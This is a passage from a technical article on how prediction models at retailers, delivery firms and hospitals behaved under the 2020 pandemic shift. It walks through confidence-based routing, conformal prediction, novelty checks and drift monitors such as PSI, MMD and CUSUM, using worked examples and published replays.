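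During the pandemic the company also began to hide products that were probably out of stock from search results. Hiding products can raise the found rate without improving the predictions. Suppose the app lists 100 products, 60 with a 90% chance of being on the shelf and 40 with a 20% chance, and customers order them equally often. Shoppers find 62% of what customers order. If the app hides the 40 scarce products, the found rate rises to 90%, but customers can no longer order the eight or so that are in stock.

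Hiding a product also stops shoppers from reporting that it is back in stock, because nobody orders it. Similarly, a bank never learns whether a payment it declined was legitimate. The retailer's own stock data may eventually show that the product is available.

In Progressive Grocer's *Instacart Has Algorithms for Avocados*, Schaaf said the found rate had returned to above 90%. Better predictions, fuller shelves and a smaller selection could each have contributed, and the rate alone doesn't show how much each did. The company's later system, which Prescott describes in *Instacart’s Item Availability Architecture*, handles this better. It tracks the selection shown to customers along with the found rate, and can adjust for the average difference between found rates and predicted scores. That difference measures model error, and the accounts of March 2020 don't report it.

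### Measured errors at a delivery company

DoorDash, which delivers mostly restaurant meals, published a rare comparison of forecasts from 2020. Cai (2020), in *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19*, describes a model that predicts orders for each region and half-hour, so that the company can arrange enough drivers. DoorDash calculates a daily score from these forecasts:

score = orders in half-hours with a forecast that was too high / all orders

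A score near zero means that almost every forecast was too low. DoorDash wants the score to stay within a fixed range, which makes it a direct check for one-sided errors. The score doesn't measure the size of the errors, so a forecast that is too low by one order counts the same as one that is too low by 50.

The old model had learned that people eat out more from March to May. When restaurants closed their dining rooms, it severely underpredicted demand, then partly recovered. Retraining risked overprediction, because models trained on pandemic data gave higher forecasts for the same past demand. Cai suggests they had learned to predict constant growth. He expected removing some of the past-demand inputs to help, but it made the forecasts worse.

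In a three-week test, the old model's score was within the target range 67% of the time and the new model's 95%. For a daily score, that is about 14 and 20 days out of 21. Cai describes demand as more predictable by the time of the test, so the results are a poor guide to how badly the old model did in March. The new model also had different settings and inputs, so the improvement can't be attributed to fresh data alone.

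DoorDash's model worked significantly better when trained on a full year of data than on eight weeks, and giving less weight to pre-pandemic data made no difference or did harm. This conflicts with Instacart's approach. A likely reason is that DoorDash's model receives recent demand as an input, so it can take the current level from there and learn daily and weekly patterns from older records, much as the French electricity forecasters kept their old curves and adjusted the weights. Instacart also made its change in the middle of the shock, when hardly any data from the new conditions existed.

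### Stylists who could overrule the algorithm

The clothing retailer Stitch Fix already had thousands of human stylists who decided what to send customers, using recommendations from its algorithms. *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) reports a talk by Tatsiana Maskalevich, the company's director of data science, at a Fortune event in September 2020. Sales of leggings, yoga pants and similar clothes had risen 350% in the previous quarter, and stylists had to anticipate tastes that the algorithms missed.

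This is the company's own account, and it includes no error rate or count of overruled recommendations. The 350% is a change in sales after the stylists had made their choices, so we can't tell from it what the algorithms would have sent on their own. It does suggest that when demand is censored, human choice can help by producing the missing sales data. Customers can't buy leggings from a box that contains only office clothes, so an algorithm trained on those sales would predict little demand for leggings. Because the stylists sent leggings anyway, there were sales records that could be used to train the algorithm.

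## Checking whether low confidence would have sent the errors to human review

Stitch Fix's stylists looked at every recommendation before a box went out. Few organisations can afford that. Confidence-based routing costs less because staff review only the predictions with low confidence scores. In 2020 it could have limited the damage only if the wrong predictions had low scores.

### An invented hospital

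Suppose a hospital's model looks for three signs of bacterial sepsis: fever, a fast heartbeat and a high white cell count. It starts at −4 and adds 2 for each sign. The result is the log-odds, which a fixed formula converts into a probability:

log-odds = −4 + 2 × number of signs

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds))

One, two or three signs give 12%, 50% and 88%. The hospital sends patients between 40% and 60% to a doctor, who always decides correctly. It treats everyone above that band as septic and everyone below it as not septic. Before the pandemic, the probabilities are exactly right. Then a virus arrives that causes all three signs, and only 20% of the patients who have them now have bacterial sepsis. A patient with one or two signs is as likely to have it as before. For every 100 patients:

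| | Model's probability | Patients before | Unreviewed errors before | Patients after | Unreviewed errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 12% | 60 | 7 | 30 | 4 |
| Two signs | 50% | 30 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Three signs | 88% | 10 | 1 | 50 | 40 |
| Total | | 100 | 8 | 100 | 44 |

Reviews fall from 30 to 20, while unreviewed errors rise from about 8 to about 44. The error rate among decisions that no doctor checks rises from 12% to 55%, which is slightly worse than chance. Meanwhile, the model's average confidence rises from 77% to 80%.

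The model would still look well calibrated to the doctors, because half of the two-sign patients they review have sepsis, as it predicts.

Most of the unreviewed errors come from two changes happening together. There would be about 10 if only the mix of patients had changed and three signs still meant an 88% probability, and about 15 if only the probability given three signs had changed.

Widening the band of predictions sent for human review doesn't help much. A band centred on 50% that includes patients at 88% must also include those at 12%, so the doctors would review everyone.

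### Distance from the boundary

The model's decision boundary is at log-odds of zero. A patient's probability depends only on which side of that boundary their log-odds fall and how far away, not on how many similar patients the training data contained. If one hospital had estimated these weights from 10,000 three-sign patients and another from ten, both models would return 88% for such a patient.

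Inputs outside the training range can even increase a model's confidence. Suppose a logistic regression adds 1 to the log-odds for each degree of temperature above 38°C. If a nurse types 386 instead of 38.6, the model adds 348 and returns a probability of almost 100%.

A decision tree behaves differently because it compares inputs with fixed cut-offs. If its highest cut-off for temperature is 39.5, it treats 40 and 386 identically. Random forests and gradient boosting combine many such trees, so their output also stops changing beyond the last cut-off. However far the input is beyond that point, the confidence stays at the level the model learned for the most extreme training cases, which may well be high.

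Many neural networks are closer to the logistic regression. They use ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so the network is made up of linear pieces. Far enough out in any direction, a single piece applies, and the gap between the scores for two outcomes usually keeps growing as inputs move further out. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that such networks almost always give high-confidence predictions there. It also proposes a training method that lowers this confidence and worked well on images.

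But extreme inputs were only a small part of the problem in 2020. Any sepsis model's training data included patients with a temperature of 39 and a fast heartbeat. In the invented hospital, one patient in ten had all three signs before the pandemic, so the model is not extrapolating when it makes its 40 new errors.

### Why calibration on old data does not protect

A model can be calibrated for one set of cases and not for another. The hypothetical model is perfectly calibrated on its old patients. After the change, its average predicted probability of bacterial sepsis is 58%, but only 24% of patients have it.

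Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all log-odds by one number, chosen so that the probabilities match the outcomes in a held-out sample of old cases. Here that number would be 1, because the old probabilities were already right. Even a number chosen in hindsight wouldn't make the routing work. Bringing three-sign patients down to 60% would take a divisor of about 5, which would put one-sign patients at 40%, so the doctors would again review everyone.

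The best-known test of this problem predates the pandemic. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared several ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty as they altered the data more and more. Two of their image tests used 16 kinds of distortion, each at five levels of intensity. Another test used 37 million records of online advertisements, in which they replaced categories at random to imitate how categories appear and disappear over time.

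Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift increased, and good calibration on unaltered data usually did not mean good calibration on shifted data. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made the probabilities less accurate. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained from different starting points, did best overall. The shifts were artificial, so the results don't show how fast confidence becomes unreliable in practice.

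More recent studies use data in chronological order. In *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data* (2025), Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues divided the results of 15 kinds of laboratory test on drug candidates into five periods. They trained models on the earlier periods, calibrated them on the next and tested them on the one after that. Strong shifts impaired the popular methods of estimating uncertainty, even though the calibration data came from the period just before the test period.

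The closest test of sending low-confidence predictions to human review involves detecting malicious Android apps. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) ran classifiers over 30 months ending in December 2024. Each month they withheld a quota of 50 to 400 of the least confident predictions, as if analysts had to check those apps, and calculated the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, for the rest.

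For most of the malware classifiers, withholding the apps they were uncertain about lowered the F1 score. This happens when too many of the withheld apps are malware that the classifier had identified correctly. One method, CADE, treats distance from the typical members of each class as a sign of error, but most of its errors were close to those members. The classifier with the highest F1 score never had the most reliable confidence ranking, so a team can't assume that its most accurate model is also the best at identifying its own errors.

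Five methods did improve at every quota. Four were versions of Transcendent, a conformal method that compares each app with labelled examples of the class the model predicts. So confidence can still be useful under shift, but a team has to test it on later data first. The classifiers in this study also received new labels every month, which few models did in the spring of 2020.

### Comparing a case with past cases

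A novelty check measures how far a case is from the training data, without using the predicted probability. One common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, adjusts for how much each input normally varies and which inputs vary together. A heart rate of 120 is less unusual in a patient with a high fever than in one without, so it adds less to the distance.

This check can catch the mistyped temperature, and it might catch a patient whose combination of laboratory values nobody had seen before. How well it works depends on which features it compares. If it uses features that a neural network learned for its own task, those features may leave out differences that were irrelevant to that task.

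*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The Mahalanobis distance separated pictures of dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. In larger tests, keeping only the most useful features improved the AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the best features were different for each kind of new image, so a team would have to know in advance what the new cases will look like to choose them.

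They also criticise using low confidence to detect novel inputs, because it measures ambiguity instead of novelty. Their experiments use images, but *Trust Issues* (2020) makes a similar claim about tabular medical data.

Another way to measure confidence is to count the past observations that support a prediction. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) tests this on film ratings in time order. The correlation between the number of observations and accuracy was only 0.043. Accuracy should rise as a system withholds more of its least supported predictions, but it failed to rise just as often as when the system withheld predictions at random. A film with thousands of old ratings can still be hard to predict if tastes have changed.

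In the invented hospital, a check set to send the rarest 5% of old patients to a doctor would let all three-sign patients through. If set to 10%, it would send all of them to a doctor and prevent the 40 errors, but only because these patients used to be rare. If the virus had instead changed the meaning of one sign, which 60 of the 100 old patients had, the same check would have missed the change.

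### Disagreement among models

An organisation can also train several models, from different starting points or on different samples of the data, and send a case to a reviewer when their predictions differ. The models tend to agree where training data is plentiful and can diverge where it is sparse, because their predictions there depend more on chance.

This makes disagreement between models a better sign of unfamiliar inputs than one model's probability. In the film-rating test, it partly compensated for the failure of the observation counts. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks were enough for most of the benefit, so the method need not require a prohibitive amount of computation. Models of the same type can still agree on a wrong answer. For example, the predictions of trees trained on similar data will all be flat beyond roughly the same cut-offs.

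Five copies of the invented hospital's model, each trained on a different sample of old patients, would all learn that three signs usually mean sepsis. With enough data, they might put the probability of sepsis at 87%, 88%, 88%, 89% and 88% for a patient with the virus. The copies would agree because the old records clearly linked these signs to sepsis, but those records no longer apply.

### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

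Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. In the usual version, a team takes labelled cases that the model was not trained on and scores how poorly each prediction fitted the true outcome. It then finds the limit that 90% of these scores do not exceed. For a new case, the set contains every outcome whose score would be within the limit. If the set contains more than one outcome, the case can go to a reviewer.

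The set contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is, if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the labelled cases and the new one is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any rank among all the scores, so it has a 90% chance of being in the lowest 90%. If the new case comes from a changed population, its score may tend to be higher than the others, and the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

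The invented hospital could score each outcome as one minus its probability. Among 100 old patients, the true outcome scored 0.12 for about 62, 0.5 for 30 and 0.88 for 8, so the limit is 0.5, and each patient's set contains the outcomes that score no higher. Patients with one or three signs get a single outcome, while those with two signs get both and go to a doctor, which is the same as the old routing rule. The sets contained the true outcome for 92% of the old patients but only 56% of the new ones.

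If the hospital recalibrated on 100 new patients with known outcomes, the limit would rise to 0.88. The 90% guarantee would hold again, but every set would contain both outcomes, so the doctors would review every patient.

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured such failures on supply-chain records from 2020. The models were gradient-boosted trees that filled in details of an order, such as its payment terms. Lee trained them on data from before February 2020, calibrated the sets on data from February to July and tested them on later orders. The target was 90%, and the table gives six of the eight tasks:

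| Detail to predict | Possible values | Sets containing the truth, February–July 2020 | Sets containing the truth, after July 2020 | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | −1.98 |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | −0.75 |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | −1.27 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | +0.47 |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | +0.18 |
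| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | +0.03 |

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, so lower entropy means greater confidence. In the three worst failures, the models became more confident as their prediction sets stopped containing the correct answer, while in the milder failures they became less confident. A reviewer who received only low-confidence orders would have seen some of the errors in the milder failures but few of those in the worst ones.

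This is direct but limited evidence of confident errors in data from 2020. The calibration data already included the first months of the pandemic, so the drops do not measure what happened in March. The worst-affected models for shipping conditions and sales groups also relied mainly on document numbers, which rarely recur. If the trees treated these numbers as quantities, all later ones would have fallen beyond the last cut-off. That can't be the whole explanation, because a comparable test within 2018 and 2019 produced drops of only 0 to 2 points. Results also varied widely between training runs. For sales groups, the average was 12.4% but the median was 0.5%.

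Dependence on one input seems to be a warning sign. Across the eight tasks, models with a larger share of importance on their top input tended to have larger drops (rank correlation 0.83). A team can calculate this share without waiting for outcomes. But Lee calculated it on data from February to July 2020, so the result doesn't show that the warning was available before the pandemic.

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the limit after each known outcome to correct the prediction sets. This restored much of the lost coverage, the share of sets that contain the true value. For sales groups, however, the adjusted sets contained 74% to 89% of all 459 possible values, so they would be of little use to someone processing an order.

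### COMPOSER, a sepsis model that can decline a case

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model built by researchers at the University of California San Diego. COMPOSER looks for sepsis 4 to 48 hours before clinicians suspect it. It has a built-in novelty check and can return "indeterminate" instead of a risk score.

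Every hour, COMPOSER takes 40 clinical variables, gives older measurements less weight and compresses the data into a shorter list of numbers. It then compares this list with two reference sets from its training data, one of hours with sepsis and one of hours without. The researchers selected the sets partly to exclude hours with too many missing values and hours that the model had predicted badly. For each set, the software calculates:

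p = reference examples at least as unusual as the new case / all reference examples

Suppose the septic and non-septic sets each contain 1,000 examples. If 30 septic and 20 non-septic examples are at least as unusual as the new patient, the values are 3% and 2%. Neither is above 5%, so COMPOSER returns "indeterminate". If either were above 5%, it would calculate a risk score. This is also conformal prediction, but it tests whether the patient's data resemble the examples, not which outcomes are plausible.

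The researchers tested the model on intensive care and emergency patients in two health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.925 and 0.953. It made no prediction for about 20% of hours among patients without sepsis and 8% among those with it. Typically, only about 1% of septic patients got no prediction during any of their septic hours, so the check rarely removed every chance to detect a case.

In intensive care at the second health system, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. COMPOSER also handles old measurements differently, so declining to score some cases can't explain the whole difference. The simpler network's figures also seem inconsistent. With sepsis in 3% of hours and the reported specificity of 67%, its positive predictive value per hour could not exceed 9%, but the paper reports 23%. Alarms may have been counted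 differently for specificity and predictive value, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Declining to classify cases also creates work. The model marked about a quarter of the hours without sepsis in intensive care as indeterminate. A ward with 20 intensive care patients without sepsis would get roughly 120 indeterminate results a day, far too many for a doctor to examine each one. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat these results differently from low scores. They suggest separating cases with missing data, for which a doctor could order tests, from other unfamiliar cases.

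The test on later patients ran from August 2019 to February 2020 and found no loss of accuracy. It ended just before COVID-19 patients began arriving at these hospitals in large numbers, so it can't show how COMPOSER would have handled them. Some might have had unfamiliar combinations of results, but others would have resembled the septic reference set closely enough to get a score. Compression could also have discarded the details that distinguish COVID-19 from bacterial sepsis, just as the image network had never learned what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

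Two emergency departments in San Diego later used the model. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes the deployed version, which still rejects unfamiliar cases. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports that the model's use was associated with a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths from sepsis. That figure covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much rejecting unfamiliar cases contributed.

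The latter paper also describes a successor that routes cases by confidence. If a score is in a range where alerts are often wrong, a language model considers 19 possible diagnoses, including influenza and COVID-19. This could help with a COVID-19 patient whose score is in that range, but one with a confidently high score would not get the second check.

### Familiar inputs with a new meaning

Distance checks and COMPOSER's reference sets can detect new inputs directly, and disagreement among models can detect them indirectly when the training data do not determine the answer. A standard conformal set calibrated on old cases responds to a new input only if the model spreads its probability over several outcomes.

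None of these methods can detect pure concept shift, in which P(X) stays the same while P(Y|X) changes. Each method calculates its result from the new patient's inputs, the old data and the trained model. If the inputs are distributed as before, the results are too, and the method declines the same share of cases. Better tuning can't fix this because the change appears only in the new outcomes, which the methods don't use.

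Two papers state this limit formally. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that, without outcomes, drift is detectable only when the inputs change, whether or not their link to the outcome changes too. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that estimating a model's accuracy on new cases without outcomes requires assumptions about the kind of shift.

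The shift in the invented hospital is not pure, because the share of three-sign patients also rises from 10% to 50%. A drift test on the whole patient population would easily detect this rise. But the test can't identify which three-sign patients have the virus, because all three-sign patients look identical to the model. It would give the same result if they all had bacterial sepsis.

To find out whether the routing rule still works, the hospital has to check some of the confident predictions. If doctors reviewed 16 randomly chosen cases from outside the 40–60% band, about ten would have three signs, and about eight of those ten would not have bacterial sepsis. If the model's 88% estimate were still right, the chance of finding eight or more such errors among ten would be about one in 700,000. A small random sample can therefore reveal a drop in accuracy this large, although culture results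 take a few days. The sample would catch few of the individual errors, so it is mainly useful for showing that the routing rule has stopped working.

### What the deployments of 2020 document

None of the published accounts of the hospital, fraud, credit, electricity and retail models discussed above describes confidence-based routing in 2020, though some organisations may have used it without publishing anything. Shashikumar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no existing sepsis algorithm had a built-in check for unusual cases, but their claim does not cover other fields.

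A few of the systems had steps that resembled sending low-confidence predictions to human review. Fraud teams first reviewed the payments with the highest scores, rather than those the model was least sure of. Instacart's app asked customers to choose a replacement when an item had a low availability score, but a score of 0.05 is a confident prediction that the item is missing.

There is therefore no direct evidence of how many errors such routing would have caught in 2020. The 44 errors in the invented hospital follow from its assumptions and are not an estimate for any real hospital. The published scores of two real models show that a review band around 50% would have been in the wrong place. At Michigan, the Epic Sepsis Model alerted staff at a predicted risk of 6%, so a band around 50% would have treated a patient just above that threshold as a confident prediction of no sepsis. At the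 Pennsylvania cancer clinics, visits without recent laboratory tests had an average predicted risk of 1.5%. Even a band from 5% to 15%, around the clinics' threshold of 10%, would have missed most of these visits.

An organisation that kept its model's confidence scores from the spring of 2020 could still test whether low confidence would have sent the errors to human review. It would need the true outcomes for a random sample of cases, including confident ones. It could then count the errors in a given low-confidence band and compare that with the number expected from reviewing as many cases at random. If the band covers 20% of cases and contains 20% of the errors, selecting cases by confidence was no better than selecting them at random.

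## Choosing monitoring signals and testing them on data from 2020

Reviewing a random sample of confident predictions can show that a model has stopped working, but few organisations can afford to do it every week. A cheaper plan is to track quantities that need no review and to draw the sample when one of them moves. The candidates become available in roughly this order:

| Signal | Available | Detects | Misses |
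|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | When the case arrives | A new mix of cases, changed or missing measurements | A change in what the same inputs mean |
| Distribution of scores | Moments later | Changes in the inputs that the model relies on | The same, and changes that cancel out |
| Alert rate | At the end of a day or week | Cases crossing the threshold, and the work they cause | Changes elsewhere on the scale |
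| Reports from users | Hours to weeks later | Alerts that look wrong | Most cases that should have had an alert |
| Measured accuracy | After the label delay | The loss itself | Small losses, and losses in small groups |

An organisation can check the inputs before the model makes a prediction, but a gradual change may still take months to show. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare provider, that predicts which chronic patients will need hospital care. In March 2023 Clalit switched to a new kit for its lactate dehydrogenase blood test. The monitoring system detected the change in mid-2023. The model used each patient's most recent result, so values from the old kit stayed in the data until the patient had another test. A message from the laboratory would have reached the model's owners months earlier.

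Input checks also cover only what the organisation records. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* points out that the attributes that define an important subgroup are often unmeasured. Infection with the new virus was one such attribute in March 2020.

A model's score condenses all the inputs into one number per case and gives little weight to inputs that hardly affect the prediction. Monitoring the distribution of scores therefore produces fewer irrelevant alarms than checking every input separately. However, if patients become older while their blood pressure readings improve, the two changes can cancel out in the scores.

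The alert rate is the easiest signal to explain to a manager, but it changes only when scores cross the threshold. If missing tests lower patients' scores from 4% to 1% and the threshold is 6%, the alert rate stays the same. It can't change under a percentile threshold like the one for the CAN score, which Kolla and colleagues studied.

### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a distribution has moved. A team divides the scores, or the values of one input, into bins. For each bin, p is the share of cases in a reference period and q is the share now:

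PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q / p)

The two factors always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin can't offset a fall in another. In the invented hospital of the last section, the scores moved like this:

| Score | p | q | (q − p) ln(q / p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.208 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.041 |
| 88% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.644 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

By convention, a PSI between 0.1 and 0.25 is a moderate change and one above 0.25 is a large change, so 0.89 would set off an alarm. The index doesn't show the direction of the change. It would also be 0.89 if high scores had become rarer by the same amount, from 50% back to 10%. A team that wants to know whether the model is raising too many alerts or missing patients has to look at the individual bins.

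The customary limits ignore the number of cases. Even when nothing has changed, chance produces an average PSI of about:

(number of bins − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

Here n and m are the numbers of cases in the two periods. With ten bins, 100 recent cases and a very large reference period, the index averages 0.09, so a small clinic's index would often exceed 0.1 in ordinary weeks. With 50 categories and 200 recent cases, the index averages about 0.25, a level that supposedly indicates a large change. An empty bin makes the index infinite, so teams usually merge rare categories.

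### Tests that compare two samples

A two-sample test calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. An alarm is usually set to trigger when the p-value falls below 0.05. For a single numerical input, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures this difference as the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions.

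Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can handle many inputs at once. It compares how similar cases are within each period with how similar they are across periods. To obtain a p-value, the software repeatedly reassigns the pooled cases to the two periods at random. The p-value is the share of these random splits that differ at least as much as the real periods do. Another option is to train a second model to distinguish old cases from new ones. If its AUROC is close to 0.5, it separates them little better than chance.

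A p-value depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the change. The table shows this for the share of patients over 65:

| Cases in each period | Share over 65 | p-value | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% to 40% | 0.14 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 50% to 51% | 0.65 | 0.0004 |
| 100,000 | 50% to 51% | 0.000008 | 0.0004 |

A significance test would give a national health system a highly significant result for a change of one percentage point that no clinician would care about, but would raise no alarm at a clinic with 100 patients for a change of ten points. A team with a lot of data therefore needs a minimum size of change for an alarm, as well as a p-value threshold.

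Even a large shift in the data is weak evidence of how much performance a model has lost. In Lee's supply-chain data from 2020, MMD, a classifier test and the PSI flagged all eight prediction tasks, including sales offices, where the prediction sets stayed reliable. The rank correlation between the size of the signal and the size of the loss was at most 0.19. Lee counted any PSI above 0.002 as a shift. The usual limit of 0.1 would have produced fewer alarms, but the correlation was too weak for it to pick out the tasks that failed.

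### Fast detection and false alarms

Suppose a team checks one figure every week. In ordinary weeks it varies at random around its average, following a normal distribution, and a model failure raises it by two standard deviations. The team can choose among three limits:

| Limit above the average | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 44 weeks | 2 weeks |
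| 3 standard deviations | 14 years | 6 weeks |
| 4 standard deviations | 600 years | 44 weeks |

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, improves on the three-standard-deviation limit by combining evidence from several weeks. Each week the team calculates how many standard deviations the monitored figure is above its average, subtracts 1 and adds the result to a running total, which is never allowed to fall below zero. An alarm sounds when the total exceeds 2.5. If the figure is two standard deviations above average every week, the total goes 1, 2, 3, and the alarm sounds in the third week. False alarms are about as rare as with the three-standard-deviation limit, but detection takes half as long. The advantage is greatest for moderate, lasting changes, because a jump as large as the surge of sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020 would cross either limit almost at once.

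*KAISEN* (2026), which presents a system for auditing clinical risk models, tested a cumulative monitor on 48 data streams with artificial shifts. At the middle of three alarm limits, the monitor detected 40 of the 48 shifts and raised 27 false alarms. For the shifts it detected, it took an average of 2.5 windows of 1,200 patients, or about 3,000 patients. A hospital that scores 100 patients a day would need a month to reach that number, and one that scores 20 a day would need five months. The strictest limit eliminated false alarms in one group of patients, but the paper warns against choosing it for that reason alone, because a degraded model keeps scoring patients until the monitor raises an alarm.

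Much of the wait to detect a shift comes from collecting enough cases. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that larger batches of satellite images generally made shifts easier to detect but took longer to fill and process. The methods differed a great deal, and one worked consistently even with the smallest batches. A team may therefore gain more by switching methods than by waiting for more data.

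A check on measured accuracy must also wait for labels. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a model that makes 300 predictions a day and whose positive predictive value drifts from 0.78 to below 0.70 in about a month. A check on 22 inputs raised sporadic alarms before the drift began, and they did not become more frequent as the drift grew. An accuracy check with a one-week label delay lagged by several simulation steps. With a one-month delay, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended. This is mostly because the delay took up 18 of the 20 steps, but a hospital in that position would have had a month of worse predictions and no usable signal.

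### Four replays of 2020

Simulated shifts may be easier or harder to detect than real ones, so the best test is to run a model and its monitor on stored data from 2020. Duckworth and colleagues did this for emergency admissions in Southampton. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital network in Mississauga, Canada. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) covered 143,049 patients in seven Toronto-area hospitals. The most recent test, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), used 589,310 emergency visits to a hospital in Western Australia.

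| Replay | Signal | Detection around the pandemic | False alarms before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duckworth and colleagues | Weekly AUROC | After the first weeks of March 2020 | No alarm rule |
| Kore and colleagues | MMD on images and model outputs | First wave, "with a delay" | Not counted |
| Subasri and colleagues | MMD on model outputs, 14-day window | April 2020 | Not reported |
| Williams and colleagues | Quarterly PSI of each input | No clear date | One input above 0.25 in at least 7 of 8 quarters |

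Label delay was hardly a problem in Southampton, because a hospital knows within hours whether it has admitted an emergency patient, but there were too few visits each week to detect the model's decline reliably. Duckworth and colleagues had 4,726 visits from 23 March, when lockdown began, to 30 April, or about 850 a week. Their interval for the AUROC over the whole period implies a margin of about ±0.027 for a single week, and the total loss was 0.030. A weekly check would have found a loss of that size significant only slightly more than half the time. Combining two weeks would raise the chance to about 86% but delay the result by another week.

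At a fixed sensitivity of 75%, the performance loss in Southampton consisted entirely of more false alarms for patients who then went home. Staff using the model could have noticed these errors case by case, possibly before they showed up in the weekly AUROC.

Kore and colleagues drew 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between the periods. If the pandemic left too few X-rays, they lengthened the period. Their classifier's average AUROC across 14 findings barely changed during the first wave, but MMD on the images and the classifier's outputs combined detected the start and end of the wave. They describe the detection delay only in general terms and plot the p-values without listing detection dates. Some delay was unavoidable because each new sample took at least 30 days to collect.

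Both periods moved forward over time. After a few months of the pandemic, this design compares pandemic images with other pandemic images, and the alarm can stop even though the model is still being used in conditions it was not built for. A fixed reference period avoids this and separates temporary changes from lasting ones. In Munich, Andonov and colleagues found that the mix of surgical cases had almost returned to its earlier state after the second wave, while anaesthetists continued to record a score for patients' general health more often than before.

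The combined method's sensitivity varied widely across the study's artificial shifts. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected a 5% enrichment with patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed 30% for patients over 65. With 500 images, it did not detect even a 50% enrichment with men. The pandemic replay also used 500 images, so COVID-19 must have changed the X-rays much more than that enrichment did, and a subtler shift could have gone unnoticed.

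The stable AUROC suggests that the classifier still recognised signs such as lung opacity, but it does not show that its output was as useful to doctors as before. Kore and colleagues used automated software to extract the true findings from radiologists' reports, and this software had no category for COVID-19. An average over 14 findings can also hide a loss in one of them. In the artificial shifts, results for single findings changed more than the averages, though they were also noisier.

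Subasri and colleagues tested a neural network that predicts whether an inpatient will die within two weeks. MMD on the model's outputs detected no shift when they compared the whole pandemic with the time before it. When they instead used a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time, it detected shifts in April 2020, during the first wave. The longer comparison presumably diluted a change that lasted only weeks. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts that same month after nurses complained, so by that standard this signal would hardly have been early.

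In the same data, one hospital changed how often it ordered certain blood tests, which did produce a detectable overall shift, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. This routine laboratory change was easier to detect at that hospital than the pandemic was across all seven. An upgrade to another blood test at two hospitals produced no detectable shift.

Neither Canadian replay measures false alarms. A monthly test with a limit of 0.05, as in the X-ray study, should produce about two false alarms over three ordinary years. A daily test with the same limit should be positive by chance on about 18 days a year, mostly in runs, because consecutive 14-day windows share 13 days. The agreement between the two studies is also not fully independent confirmation, because they share several researchers and the MMD test, and two of the seven hospitals belong to the network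 that supplied the X-rays.

Williams and colleagues, who provide the longest record, trained an admission model on visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it every quarter from 2018 to 2023. The PSI of the presenting complaint, the reason a patient gives for coming, exceeded 0.25 in all but one of the 24 quarters. Each quarter had about 19,000 visits, so chance can't explain the change in complaints, but the model at first performed about as well as it had in training. A hospital using the customary limit of 0.25 would have had an alarm almost continuously from 2018, so it would have learned nothing from the alarm in 2020.

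The time since a patient's last emergency visit looks like a better signal. Its PSI was between 0.1 and 0.25 in 2018 and 2019 and above 0.25 in most quarters after 2020, while the model's performance deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022. But the chart has six inputs and covers only one pandemic, so one input could easily match the deterioration by coincidence.

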